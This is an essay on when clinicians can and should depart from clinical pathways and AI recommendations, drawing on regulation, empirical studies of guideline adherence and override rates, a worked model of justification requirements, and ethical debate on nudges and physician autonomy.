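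For AI that it classes as high-risk, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

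These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, so the protection may not reach most diagnostic software until then. Gitau points out that the Act also doesn't settle who is responsible when a clinician and an AI get a diagnosis wrong together.

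In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Decision support software can fall outside that category if it meets several conditions. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this in January 2026. According to *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the revision distinguishes more clearly between software that is a device and software that isn't, and it places autonomous AI agents in the regulated group.

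The condition gives developers a reason to explain the basis for their software's recommendations, since a product that does so may avoid FDA review. The sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe described would have trouble meeting it, because she couldn't find out why it had flagged her patient. But the test covers only what the software makes available, not whether a doctor has time to read the explanation or faces consequences for disagreeing with the software. The FDA also doesn't regulate how physicians practise.

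Some lawmakers want to let AI act without a clinician's approval. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber, and Utah is piloting an AI agent that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs. A clinician who never sees a prescription cannot override it. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, and at most 5% supported AI issuing new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. For prescriptions that went wrong, respondents placed more responsibility on health systems, regulators and AI companies than on individuals. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had flagged the case as uncertain and passed it to a clinician.

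### A right to override and its cost

Most of the arrangements in the earlier sections would be compatible with a legal right to override. The clinicians in the antibiotic trial could always prescribe, and the oncologists in Tennessee could cancel any referral. Under UnitedHealthcare's former reward scheme, an oncologist could leave the pathway for a patient with a failing heart, although one such decision could cost the practice $15,000. Article 14 would seem to allow all three arrangements, because in each of them someone could disregard the output.

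The Act might even allow a hard stop, because it protects the power of whoever oversees the system, and a hospital could give that job to a pharmacist or a senior physician. The bedside clinician would then need permission to override, as Beebe believed she did, but the hospital could still truthfully say that a human can reverse every output.

Malpractice law also does little to ease the burden on clinicians who override a recommendation. Courts compensate patients for harm, and they don't usually hear from a nurse who spent an hour documenting a false alarm or a clinician whose score fell because of a sensible refusal. An employer that pushes staff to follow bad advice may eventually share liability for an injury, but the clinician faces the pressure long before that and may also be sued.

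Protection against discipline addresses this more directly, which is why National Nurses United campaigns for a right to override AI without fear of punishment. Such a right would have helped Beebe if her account of the rules at UC Davis was correct. It would need careful wording because no hospital should have to keep a nurse who ignores sepsis alerts out of indifference. UC Davis says it disciplines staff for an override only when it is blatantly against standards of care, and a law or union contract could make such a policy enforceable.

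A ban on discipline wouldn't remove the other obstacles to overriding. Hart needed a physician who could change the fluid order within minutes, and a contract that protected his job wouldn't have provided one. To make overriding workable, the contract would also have to specify whom a nurse can call, how quickly that person must answer, and whether the hospital counts a justified override against anyone's score.

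## Whether clinicians' departures help patients

A protected right to override recommendations helps patients if clinicians usually use it to choose better treatment, but harms them if most departures come from habit or error. Adherence and override rates can't show which is true, because they don't measure how the same patients would have done on the recommended treatment. VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* observes that many medical commentators urge clinicians to follow guidelines, but that no analysis of patients' welfare supports the belief that this is better than letting clinicians decide.

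### Why patients on and off a pathway are hard to compare

A simple comparison of patients treated on and off a pathway can mislead because of selection bias, a difference in results that comes from who is in each group rather than how doctors treated them. Doctors tend to take sicker and more unusual patients off the pathway. For example, a woman with breast cancer whose heart is too weak for the pathway's chemotherapy would probably do worse than average on any treatment, so counting her in the off-pathway group makes the pathway look better than it is. Selection bias can also make departures look better than they are, such as when doctors skip a treatment for patients who are barely ill and would recover anyway.

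Researchers can adjust for differences between the groups, but only for those that somebody recorded. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the records of American veterans with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that makes a stroke about five times as likely. In trials, anticoagulants such as warfarin prevent about two thirds of these strokes. But the veterans who took one had slightly more strokes than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and the risk of dying. The researchers think physicians tended to treat the patients at higher risk of stroke, which would make the drugs look ineffective in the records.

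### Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation

Warfarin also more than doubles the risk of major bleeding, so physicians have to choose whom to treat. From 2006, American guidelines based that choice on the CHADS2 score. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. The guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two points or more.

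Abaluck and colleagues studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients in the Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They searched physicians' notes to find when each physician first mentioned the score. After that date, the share of low-scoring patients whom physicians treated fell by about 5 percentage points, but their treatment of high-scoring patients hardly changed. They still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so most departures were not due to ignorance of it.

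To judge the departures, the researchers estimated how an anticoagulant would affect each veteran's risk of stroke. They used patient-level data from eight trials that had assigned anticoagulants at random, which removes the selection bias. They used a machine-learning model to look for characteristics associated with a larger or smaller reduction in strokes, including some that CHADS2 leaves out, such as blood pressure readings and haemoglobin. When they trained the model on seven trials and tested it on the eighth, it exaggerated the differences between patients roughly twofold, so they scaled its predictions down before applying them to the veterans.

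By these estimates, treatment lowered the yearly risk of stroke by 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range and by 3 points for those near the bottom. The trials did not reliably show which patients were more likely to bleed because of the drug, so the researchers assumed it added 1.8 points to everyone's risk of bleeding.

Physicians treated about half of the veterans. The table shows how many strokes the same number of prescriptions would prevent in a year if they went to different patients.

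| Who gets the drug | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Those whom physicians chose | 49.4% | 202 |
| Those with the highest CHADS2 scores | 56.3% | 230 |
| Those with the largest estimated benefit | 60.3% | 247 |

Physicians did no better than if they had picked patients at random. Following CHADS2 strictly would have prevented 14% more strokes, and following the fuller rule 22% more, with no more bleeding if the assumption about bleeding holds. If every physician had known about the score but remained free to depart from it, the number of strokes prevented per bleed would have risen by only about 1%.

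### What the physicians may have known

These figures are evidence against departures only if physicians had no useful knowledge that the model lacked. To look for such knowledge, Abaluck and colleagues used the veterans' records to identify which kinds of patients physicians preferred to treat. In the trials, patients of those kinds had not benefited more than the model predicted.

The researchers also considered factors that the trials had not recorded but that a careful doctor might weigh, such as dizziness, Parkinson's disease, alcohol abuse, earlier bleeds and a history of not taking medicines. These factors explained very little about who got the drug. Physicians did avoid giving it to frail patients, but even among patients with a similar risk of dying, the fuller rule would have prevented 19% more strokes per bleed.

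Fear of bleeding may explain some of the rest. Abaluck and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians overestimated the rate of brain bleeds on warfarin more than tenfold. They also cite research showing that physicians changed their prescribing for other patients after one of their patients on the drug bled.

Neither check can detect knowledge that appears in no record, and the veterans' data suggest that physicians may have had some. Treated patients had more strokes, possibly because physicians chose patients whose higher risk was not captured in the recorded variables. Faulty records could also explain the result. At one veterans' hospital, 40% of patients whose codes indicated a current stroke had only had one in the past, though the researchers tried to avoid this problem by excluding patients with a history of stroke. They acknowledge that if physicians did have unrecorded knowledge,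 the study understates how well they chose.

### When the patients who benefit most may also bleed most

The assumption that an anticoagulant adds the same bleeding risk for everyone mattered more. When the same five researchers dropped it in a later version of the work, their conclusion nearly reversed. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a set of conference slides by Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), reports that the veterans with the most to gain from stroke prevention also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding before treatment, a risk that CHADS2 does not take into account.

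The trials can't show whether the drug adds more bleeding for these patients. According to Chan's abstract for *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, they weren't designed to test this. The patients they enrolled also had a lower risk of bleeding without the drug, averaging 2.7%, compared with an estimated 5.0% among the veterans.

Suppose a drug causes an average of 2.4 extra bleeds per 100 patients, and a physician can treat only one of two patients.

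| Per 100 patients like this one | High-risk patient | Low-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeds without the drug | 10 | 2 |
| Extra bleeds if equal for everyone | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Strokes prevented per extra bleed | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Extra bleeds if 40% of the patient's own risk | 4 | 0.8 |
| Strokes prevented per extra bleed | 1.5 | 3.75 |

If the drug causes the same amount of extra bleeding in both patients, the high-risk patient should get it, consistent with CHADS2. If the extra bleeding rises with the patient's risk, the low-risk patient is the better choice for the drug.

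In simulations using the veterans' data, no physician does better than CHADS2 if the added bleeding is unrelated to the benefit. If the added bleeding is proportional to the patient's underlying risk, more than 90% of physicians do better than the score, but treating patients at random can too. Physicians seem to have taken bleeding risk into account when they departed from the guideline.

The slides show that the 22% figure depends on the first assumption. They don't prove the physicians right, because nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The researchers also looked for the rule whose worse result under the two assumptions was the least bad. This rule favours patients with a large benefit but keeps the average bleeding risk of those treated equal to that of all patients. According to Chan, it may do significantly better than physicians' current decisions. Ranking patients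 by how likely physicians as a group were to treat them did better than strictly following the known guidelines. The physicians' combined judgement may therefore be useful even where individual physicians are inconsistent.

Evidence on cancer drugs makes the second assumption more plausible. Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025), in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, studied older Americans who started these drugs. Hospital admissions for serious side effects rose 2.5 times as much among patients near the top of the risk range as among those near the bottom, but the high-risk patients were only a quarter as likely to be in a trial. Anticoagulants may differ, but a doctor who withholds a drug from a frail patient may be allowing for a harm that the trials could easily have missed.

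Such patients are common. One in five people on Medicare has at least five chronic conditions, according to the 2025 slides, while most guidelines cover one disease at a time. Shah, van Walraven and colleagues point out that atrial fibrillation guidelines also do not account for the chance that a patient will die of something else first. That risk may reduce the expected benefit of an anticoagulant.

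### Rules and discretion in adolescent mental health care

Cuddy and Currie (2020), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, approached selection bias differently, without trial data. They followed 45,223 privately insured American children for at least two years after a first insurance claim for anxiety, depression or a related adjustment disorder. They sorted the drugs that doctors prescribed into three groups:

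- drugs that the FDA had approved for such children, which 4% of the sample received
- "grey-area" drugs, which lacked that approval but fitted the guidelines of professional societies (10%)
- "red-flag" drugs, such as antipsychotics or long courses of certain sedatives, which fitted neither (4%)

Severely ill children are more likely to get strong drugs, so in a simple comparison the effects of their illness would look like effects of the drugs. To avoid this, Cuddy and Currie used differences in the local supply of clinicians and their prescribing habits. If doctors in one place often prescribe antipsychotics, a child there is more likely to get one than an equally ill child elsewhere. Comparing such children comes close to a random experiment, provided local habits don't affect the children in some other way. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between areas, but an area might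 lose good therapists just as its doctors start prescribing more antipsychotics, and the adjustment wouldn't account for that.

Cuddy and Currie found that red-flag prescribing increased self-harm, emergency visits and costs. The 2022 revision of their paper also reported that grey-area prescribing lowered costs and hospital use over two years without increasing self-harm, and that children on approved drugs had less self-harm at first but higher costs. The grey-area result is less prominent in the latest working paper, *Rules vs. Discretion*, whose abstract mentions only the harm from red-flag drugs. The study was published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2026 as *Rules versus Discretion*.

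If the grey-area result holds, doctors did well when they had some choice within a professional guideline and badly when they prescribed outside every guideline. But the method measures the effect on children whose drug depended on where they lived. It provides little evidence about children whose symptoms would have led almost any doctor to depart from the guidelines, and those departures are the easiest to defend. The study also covers first treatments, when the doctor has seen little of how the child responds, so discretion may be more valuable after two approved drugs have failed.

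Some of this discretion is habit. Cuddy and Currie cite survey data in which a doctor's favourite drug for a condition usually made up 60% of that doctor's prescriptions for it, while patients' demographics explained little of the choice.

### Expert reviews of overridden alerts

Reviewers can also judge departures one at a time. For Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues' *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), two pharmacists read the records behind 307 alerts that physicians had overridden at two hospitals in Riyadh. They judged 79.5% of the overrides appropriate. The share varied widely by type of alert, and these are the main ones:

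| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from injection to tablets | 18 | 100% |
| Egg allergy | 40 | 95% |
| Dose outside the usual range | 36 | 89% |
| Duplicate drug | 37 | 86% |
| Drug interaction | 37 | 84% |
| Drug allergy | 37 | 62% |
| New drug allergy | 37 | 43% |

Physicians could be right to override an alert even when it followed the software's rules. All 40 egg allergy alerts followed the rules, but the pharmacists agreed with 38 of the overrides. Duplicate alerts that followed the rules could also be a nuisance. For example, a physician who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several.

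The pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, but about 80% of all alerts concerned duplicates, so the 79.5% does not represent the hospitals as a whole. Weighting each type by how often physicians overrode it raises the share of appropriate overrides to roughly 87%. However, in a pilot with 92 randomly chosen alerts, the reviewers had judged only 59% of overrides appropriate. They were still developing their criteria, so the result may depend heavily on what reviewers count as appropriate. An American hospital study that Alsaidan and colleagues cite found 60%. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, the part of *Making Healthcare Safer IV* that covers drug alerts, likewise concludes that the type of alert largely determines how many overrides are appropriate.

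A review like this compares a decision with the patient's record, which makes it good at finding useless alerts and dangerous habits, such as dismissing allergy warnings. But it doesn't count patients who came to harm, and it leaves out the alerts physicians accepted, some of which they should perhaps have overridden.

The share of overrides that are good depends on the quality of the advice as well as on the clinicians. In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, nearly all the red warnings that physicians reviewed were sound, so most overrides were probably mistakes. When most alerts are irrelevant, a clinician can be right most of the time by dismissing them all.

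### Reasons that are hard to put in writing

Pharmacists and economists who review medical records will miss a good reason that nobody wrote down. Often the physician was in a hurry, but some reasons are hard to put into words. A physician may watch a patient feel for the arm of the chair before sitting, notice that her husband answers every question about her tablets, and decide that she won't manage warfarin and its regular blood tests. The note might say only "not a good candidate". Such impressions can be informative. The CONCERN model, for example, uses nurses' notes of this kind to predict which patients will deteriorate.

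A physician may correctly sense a risk but be unable to explain it. Another, whose last patient on warfarin bled, may feel just as sure that the next one will, and find that equally hard to justify on a form. Requiring a written reason discourages both, and the hospital can't tell from the record which of them was right. It might be able to if it asked physicians to estimate the chance that the patient will fall or bleed within a year. Physicians can do this even when they can't explain their worry, and the hospital could later check how often their estimates were more accurate than the risk score's.

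## What the cases share and where they differ

A hospital that requires physicians to give a written reason for departing from a pathway will discourage some departures that would have helped the patient and some that would have done harm. How many of each depends on how much work the requirement adds, who reads the reason and what they do with it. The table compares twelve arrangements on these points.

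| Case | What departing costs | Who reads the reason | What happens afterwards | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested alternatives to antibiotics | Nothing | No reason asked | Nothing | Unneeded prescribing 5.0 points below control, not significant |
| Justification prompt for antibiotics | A typed sentence | Colleagues who open the record | The sentence stays in the record | 7.0 points below control |
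| Allergy alerts, Alabama | A menu choice | Apparently nobody | The order goes through | 98.9% overridden |
| Ten-tablet opioid default | Typing another number | No reason asked | Nothing | Small prescriptions up 7.6 points |
| Default palliative care order, hospitals | Cancelling within 24 hours | None described | No consultation | Consultations 43.9%, against 16.6% |
| Default palliative care referral, cancer clinics | A reply within 48 hours, with a reason | The trial's staff | Nobody calls the patient | Visits 43.9%, against 8.3% |
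| Red warnings from AI Consult, Nairobi | A click | No reason asked, but managers see a score | Coaching | 20% of visits left in red, against about 40% |
| Block on warfarin with an antibiotic | A phone call, or stopping the other drug | A pharmacist | The patient may wait for a drug | 57.2% not reordered, against 13.5% |
| Cancer pathway, Roswell Park | A menu choice and a typed line | Senior nurses, sometimes specialists | Review after the decision | 84% on pathway, no comparison |
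| Anthem's cancer payments | $350 at the start and $350 a month | No reason counts | No payment | On-pathway regimens 62.2%, up from 57.1% |
| Sepsis bundle (SEP-1) | A failed case for the hospital | Whoever scores the case, for reduced fluid only | A lower hospital score | No fall in deaths beyond the trend |
| naviHealth's 1% target | A missed target | Supervisors see the total | Possible discipline, former staff say | None isolated |

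The effects can't be ranked against each other because an override rate and the share of patients seen by a specialist measure different things, and because some rows have no proper comparison group.

In every row except the warfarin block, the person deciding could choose otherwise without permission. A hospital or insurer could therefore call eleven of the twelve arrangements optional in the everyday sense. Knowing that the allergy alerts and the default consultations were both optional would not have helped anyone predict how often they were followed. Prescribers in Alabama followed about 1% of the alerts, while doctors let more than 90% of the default consultations stand.

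How hard it is to depart from a recommendation is a better guide to its effect. The fairest comparisons keep the advice the same and change only that difficulty. Strom and Schinnar describe a warfarin alert that blocked the order, and clinicians reordered the drug about half as often after it as after a pharmacist's phone call. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* reports that consultations more than doubled when clinicians had to opt out of them instead of requesting them. In Nairobi, red warnings made little difference until managers began scoring and coaching clinicians, although Penda also made the software faster in those weeks.

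Extra work doesn't explain every effect, though. The peer comparison emails tested in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reduced prescribing without adding work to any order. Extra work also can't deter decisions that clinicians weren't going to make, which may be why the justification prompt had no detectable effect in the pilot by Persell and colleagues.

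Who reads the reason also seems to matter, as the contrast between Alabama's menu and the antibiotic prompt suggests.

### An invented example with 100 patients

The numbers in this example are made up. A pathway recommends a treatment for 100 patients, and a clinician who is free to choose would depart from it for 30 of them. The departure is right for 18 patients, who each gain one unit of health, and wrong for the other 12, who each lose one. The departures therefore produce a net gain of 18 − 12 = 6 units of health.

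The hospital now requires a written reason, and the clinician gives up 10 of the 30 departures. The result depends on which ones:

| Departures given up | Right departures left | Wrong departures left | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| 8 wrong, 2 right | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| 4 wrong, 6 right | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 1 wrong, 9 right | 9 | 11 | −2 |

If the requirement deters W wrong departures and R right ones, the new net value is (18 − R) − (12 − W), or 6 + W − R. The requirement helps only if W is greater than R, that is, if most of the departures it deters are wrong.

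We would expect the row with 4 wrong and 6 right if the requirement deterred departures at random, since 60% of the original departures were right. A requirement that deters departures only by being annoying therefore makes things worse when most departures are right. To break even here, the requirement has to deter 5 of the 12 wrong departures and only 5 of the 18 right ones, so it must be one and a half times as likely to deter a wrong departure as a right one. This could happen if clinicians drop a departure when they can't think of a good reason for it. It is less likely if they drop departures because they are tired or because their reasons are hard to put into words.

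A hospital could easily mistake a rise in the share of justified departures for a benefit to patients. If 18 of 30 departures would have been right, and the requirement deterred 5 right and 5 wrong ones, 13 of the remaining 20 would be right. The share would have risen from 60% to 65%, but patients would have gained nothing overall. Reviewing clinicians' written reasons can't reveal this, because nobody wrote a reason for the patients who lost out. The hospital would have to compare its clinicians with others who don't face the requirement.

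The example leaves out two possible benefits. Writing a reason may lead a clinician to choose a better departure from the pathway, such as a lower dose. The reasons may also help future patients, but only if a committee reads them and fixes the pathway.

### Adding time and unequal stakes

Suppose that writing each reason subtracts 0.05 of a unit because the clinician has less time for other patients. Writing reasons for the 20 remaining departures then subtracts one unit in total, so the three results fall to +11, +3 and −3. The requirement now helps only if at least 6 of the 10 deterred departures would have been wrong. If each reason subtracted 0.3 of a unit, the writing would cancel the whole gain even in the best of the three cases.

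The stakes also differ between decisions. Let g be what a patient gains from a right departure, h what a patient loses from a wrong one, N the number of reasons written and c the cost of writing each. The requirement then changes the result by:

hW − gR − cN

If we ignore the time physicians spend writing justifications, requiring them helps when the share of deterred departures from the pathway that were wrong is greater than g/(g + h). Here g is the benefit lost when a right departure is deterred, and h is the harm avoided when a wrong one is deterred. If g and h are equal, the requirement helps when more than half of the deterred departures were wrong.

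If a right departure does three units of good and a wrong one still does one unit of harm, as might be true of withholding two litres of fluid from patients whose kidneys can't clear it, the threshold rises to 75%. Deterring 8 wrong departures and 2 right ones then gains only 2 units, and deterring 4 wrong and 6 right ones loses 14. If a wrong departure does three units of harm and a right one does one unit of good, the threshold falls to 25%, and deterring 4 wrong and 6 right ones gains 6. Daily methotrexate for arthritis is an extreme case, because a wrong order can kill.

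Hospitals seldom know W and R, but they often have a fair idea of g and h. So before they have any data on whom a requirement deters, they can judge whether it would have to be very selective to be worthwhile.

### Reasons for departing but not for following

Nearly all of these arrangements put the burden of justification on the clinician who departs from the pathway. A sensible argument for this is that the committee that wrote the pathway has already given its reasons for the recommended treatment, so copying them into every record would add nothing. The reasons for a departure are not known until the clinician explains them.

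But the committee's reasons apply to a typical patient. A clinician who follows the pathway has also decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that this patient is typical, and no one asks about that decision. In the invented example, the clinician followed the pathway for 70 patients. Suppose 7 of them should have had different care. The hospital would learn nothing about these 7 from the clinician's explanations of the 30 departures. The requirement may even increase their number by deterring clinicians from departing from the pathway when they should.

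The burden of the obvious remedy, asking for a written reason either way, would slightly outweigh the benefit if it led the clinician to notice 3 of the 7 mistakes. Patients would gain 3 units, but writing 70 more reasons at 0.05 of a unit each would take 3.5 units of work. Asking about only a random tenth of the patients wouldn't help, because it would reduce the burden and the benefit in proportion. The American medical boards' guidance on AI does not go as far as asking for a reason either way.

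Asking for reasons selectively might bring more benefit than burden. Suppose the software could pick out 20 of the 70 patients whose illnesses the pathway doesn't cover well, and that 5 of the 7 mistakes were among them. The burden of giving reasons for these 20 would be one unit, and the benefit would be about two if mistakes were discovered at the same rate. Both calculations are generous estimates of the benefit, because they assume that nobody changes a right decision to a wrong one.

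Requiring doctors to justify following a recommendation as well as departing from it also removes part of the deterrent against departing. If doctors had to type a sentence whether or not they prescribed an antibiotic for a cold, prescribing would no longer take more work than refusing. That would be a loss for colds, because the extra work pushes doctors towards an answer that is nearly always right, but an improvement for a new AI model whose error rate nobody has measured on local patients. The case for requiring justification only for departures is therefore as strong as the evidence for the recommendation.

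The wording of the question matters too. "Why are you following the pathway?" invites the answer "It is the pathway". It would be more useful to ask what might make the plan wrong for this patient. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025), a proposal by two computer scientists and an intensive care doctor, recommends building this kind of prompt into medical software. The paper calls this cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a habitual judgement so that people consider evidence against it. It does not include a trial of such a tool.

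### Whose interest physician autonomy serves

None of these sums gives any weight to the physician's freedom for its own sake. One argument for leaving it out has three premises:

1. Physicians have authority over treatment because this serves patients.
2. Authority that someone holds for another person's benefit extends only as far as it benefits that person.
3. Physicians sometimes treat patients worse by their own judgement than they would by following a rule.

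If all three are true, a hospital that imposes the rule in those cases takes nothing from physicians that they were entitled to keep.

A defender of physician autonomy can accept all three premises and still object to many restrictions. The third premise applies only sometimes, and it is often unclear whether it applies in a given case. When researchers studying veterans with atrial fibrillation changed one assumption about bleeding, the ranking of physicians and the guideline reversed. The second premise also applies to hospitals and insurers. If a physician's authority has to serve the patient, so does the authority of a company that sets a target for nursing-home stays, and saving money doesn't by itself serve the patient.

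A pathway written around a disease also contains no information about what an individual patient values. *Nudges and hard choices* describes the usual view in medical ethics and law that the duty to benefit patients is limited by their right to decide according to their own values, for example when they weigh comfort against a longer life. If a patient prefers comfort, the physician has to be able to depart from the pathway. *The patient perspective in health care networks* raises a similar worry about hospitals that divide services among themselves, where automatically placing patients on a care pathway could violate their autonomy because they can't choose how they are treated.

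This defence works only when physicians use their freedom to carry out their patients' wishes. At the cancer clinics Parikh and colleagues studied, reducing oncologists' control over referrals gave patients more say in them.

Physicians may also have a claim of their own, based on responsibility. If they will have to answer for an injury, it seems unfair to make them carry out an order they believe will cause it. That would justify Adam Hart's refusal to give fluid to the dialysis patient. But it supports a right to refuse, which is narrower than a right to choose the treatment.

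### Whether defaults respect judgement

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised defaults as a way to improve decisions without taking away anyone's freedom, and they call such measures nudges. *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* defines a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without restricting people's options or changing the outcomes of those options. The argument for defaults is that some option will take effect if nobody acts, so a hospital may as well choose the one that is best for most patients. Clinicians who disagree can change it, so they lose nothing.

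With orders, some option must take effect, because without a default order the patient gets no consultation. This is less true of a form field, which a hospital can leave blank, as one did when it removed its default of 20 opioid tablets.

The claim that clinicians lose nothing is more doubtful. *Choosing how to decide*, which discusses end-of-life decisions, quotes two objections to nudges. Hausman and Welch object that a nudge can replace a person's own judgement with its designer's. Dworkin objects that people often don't know they are being nudged. Keeping an option available answers neither objection if the doctor never noticed the default.

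Defenders reply, with good reason, that unaided judgement is less rational than these objections suppose. According to *Nudges and hard choices*, people are significantly less likely to agree to an operation when told it has a 10% chance of failure than when the same risk is worded differently. Someone has to choose the wording, and every version influences people. *Choosing how to decide* adds that some nudges improve reasoning by correcting a predictable mistake, and that clinicians can tell patients beforehand what sorts of influence to expect.

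A hospital can be equally open with its physicians. It could add a line to the opioid form stating who chose ten tablets and why, or that nobody had a clinical reason for the number. This would meet Dworkin's objection but not fully meet Hausman and Welch's, because a tired doctor may know where the number came from and still leave it unchanged.

This work is mostly about doctors who nudge patients, whereas clinical pathways influence the doctors themselves. When a physician rather than a patient leaves a default in place, the health at risk is someone else's. That makes it easier to justify influencing physicians for the patient's good, but it also makes it worse if physicians stop thinking, since patients rely on their judgment.

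In *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, several physicians found defaults, such as assuming that a patient wants resuscitation, useful in emergencies where the right course was fairly clear. They worried more about using defaults in "gray areas, like palliative care decisions". Yet the two default orders with the largest effects on care were both for palliative care. Those defaults are easier to defend because they arranged a conversation, which the patient could refuse, and did not limit anyone's treatment.

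A ten-tablet default is clearly a nudge under the definition above. Required justification is a borderline case, because the clinician keeps every option but must leave a permanent statement in the record when departing from the pathway. A lost payment directly changes the outcome of departing, so an insurer can't defend it by saying that it preserves choice.

### Whether professionals owe an explanation

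Another argument is that expertise carries a duty to give reasons. Patients trust physicians to make decisions that patients can't easily check, so physicians should be willing to explain those decisions to people who are affected by them or competent to judge them. If so, a rule that requires a reason only enforces an existing duty and doesn't take away any freedom that physicians had.

This argument is persuasive when colleagues read the reason and can answer it, as at Roswell Park. It is weaker when a menu accepts "patient is not pregnant" as a reply to a warning about two interacting drugs, because that reply doesn't explain the decision. The argument also doesn't show that physicians owe reasons to an insurer that will count the departure against them whatever the reason. A general duty to explain would also apply when physicians follow the pathway.

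The hardest objection to required justification is that some experts make correct judgements they can't explain. Sokol and colleagues give the example of nurses in newborn intensive care units who recognised that babies were developing life-threatening infections before seeing the blood test results, but could not say how. A form that accepted only stated reasons would have discouraged these nurses from acting.

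But the example also partly supports the duty to explain. Researchers went through individual cases with the nurses and worked out which signs the nurses had been responding to. Some were the opposite of the signs that matter in adults. The findings held up in other hospitals and became the basis of a training programme. The nurses did have reasons, and other babies benefited once skilled interviewers had helped put those reasons into words after the event. A text box that a nurse must complete before acting would probably not have produced the same result, so a hospital could reasonably let such a departure go ahead and ask about it later.

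### Whether constant pathway use weakens skill

Nanan, Poulton and Champion (2012), in *Clinical pathways*, consider how pathways affect physicians over a career. They accept that pathways have reduced erratic decisions, saved money and improved some outcomes. But they argue that doctors become experts by reasoning about patients, and that doctors can learn from a pathway how to treat a condition without having to ask why. In their view, doctors who train on pathways will therefore reason less well. Under many pathways, users are supposed to call an experienced clinician when something unexpected happens, so the pathways depend on expertise that they may be preventing the next generation from acquiring.

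Their main example is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. They write that many doctors automatically start the full pathway for patients whose blood is only mildly acidic or not acidic at all, even though these patients might do better with extra insulin injected under the skin. They doubt that such doctors could stabilise a severe case in a small rural clinic without the pathway to consult. They also cite reports of airline pilots who had lost the ability to fly manually or improvise in an unfamiliar emergency.

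The argument has little direct evidence. Nanan and colleagues offer examples from medicine and analogies from other fields, but no measurements of physicians' skill before and after they used pathways. The Memphis trainees who kept prescribing 20 tablets after the default was removed fit the argument. The Nairobi clinicians may be evidence against it, because they received fewer red warnings at the first check as they continued to use the tool.

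Critics can also question how much skill there is to lose. According to Sokol and colleagues, two common causes of diagnostic error, sticking to a first impression and reaching a conclusion before considering all the evidence, appear to be more frequent among experts. Losing a skill also matters only if people will need it. Nanan and colleagues themselves call the decline of mental arithmetic since the pocket calculator harmless. A physician who always has the pathway available may not need to remember the steps for ketoacidosis.

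Even so, a physician needs enough understanding to recognise a patient whom the pathway doesn't fit, because that judgement can't be left to the pathway. This is the part of the argument that still holds after the replies. It matters most for trainees, who may never have made a clinical decision without the software, and for rural doctors, who may have nobody to call.

Having to write a reason for departing from a pathway gives physicians practice in using their own judgment only when they have already recognised an exception. They would get more practice if they entered their own plan before seeing the recommendation, as some radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Doing this for every patient would take too long, but a teaching hospital could do it for a few patients a week and discuss the cases where the trainee's plan differed from the recommendation.
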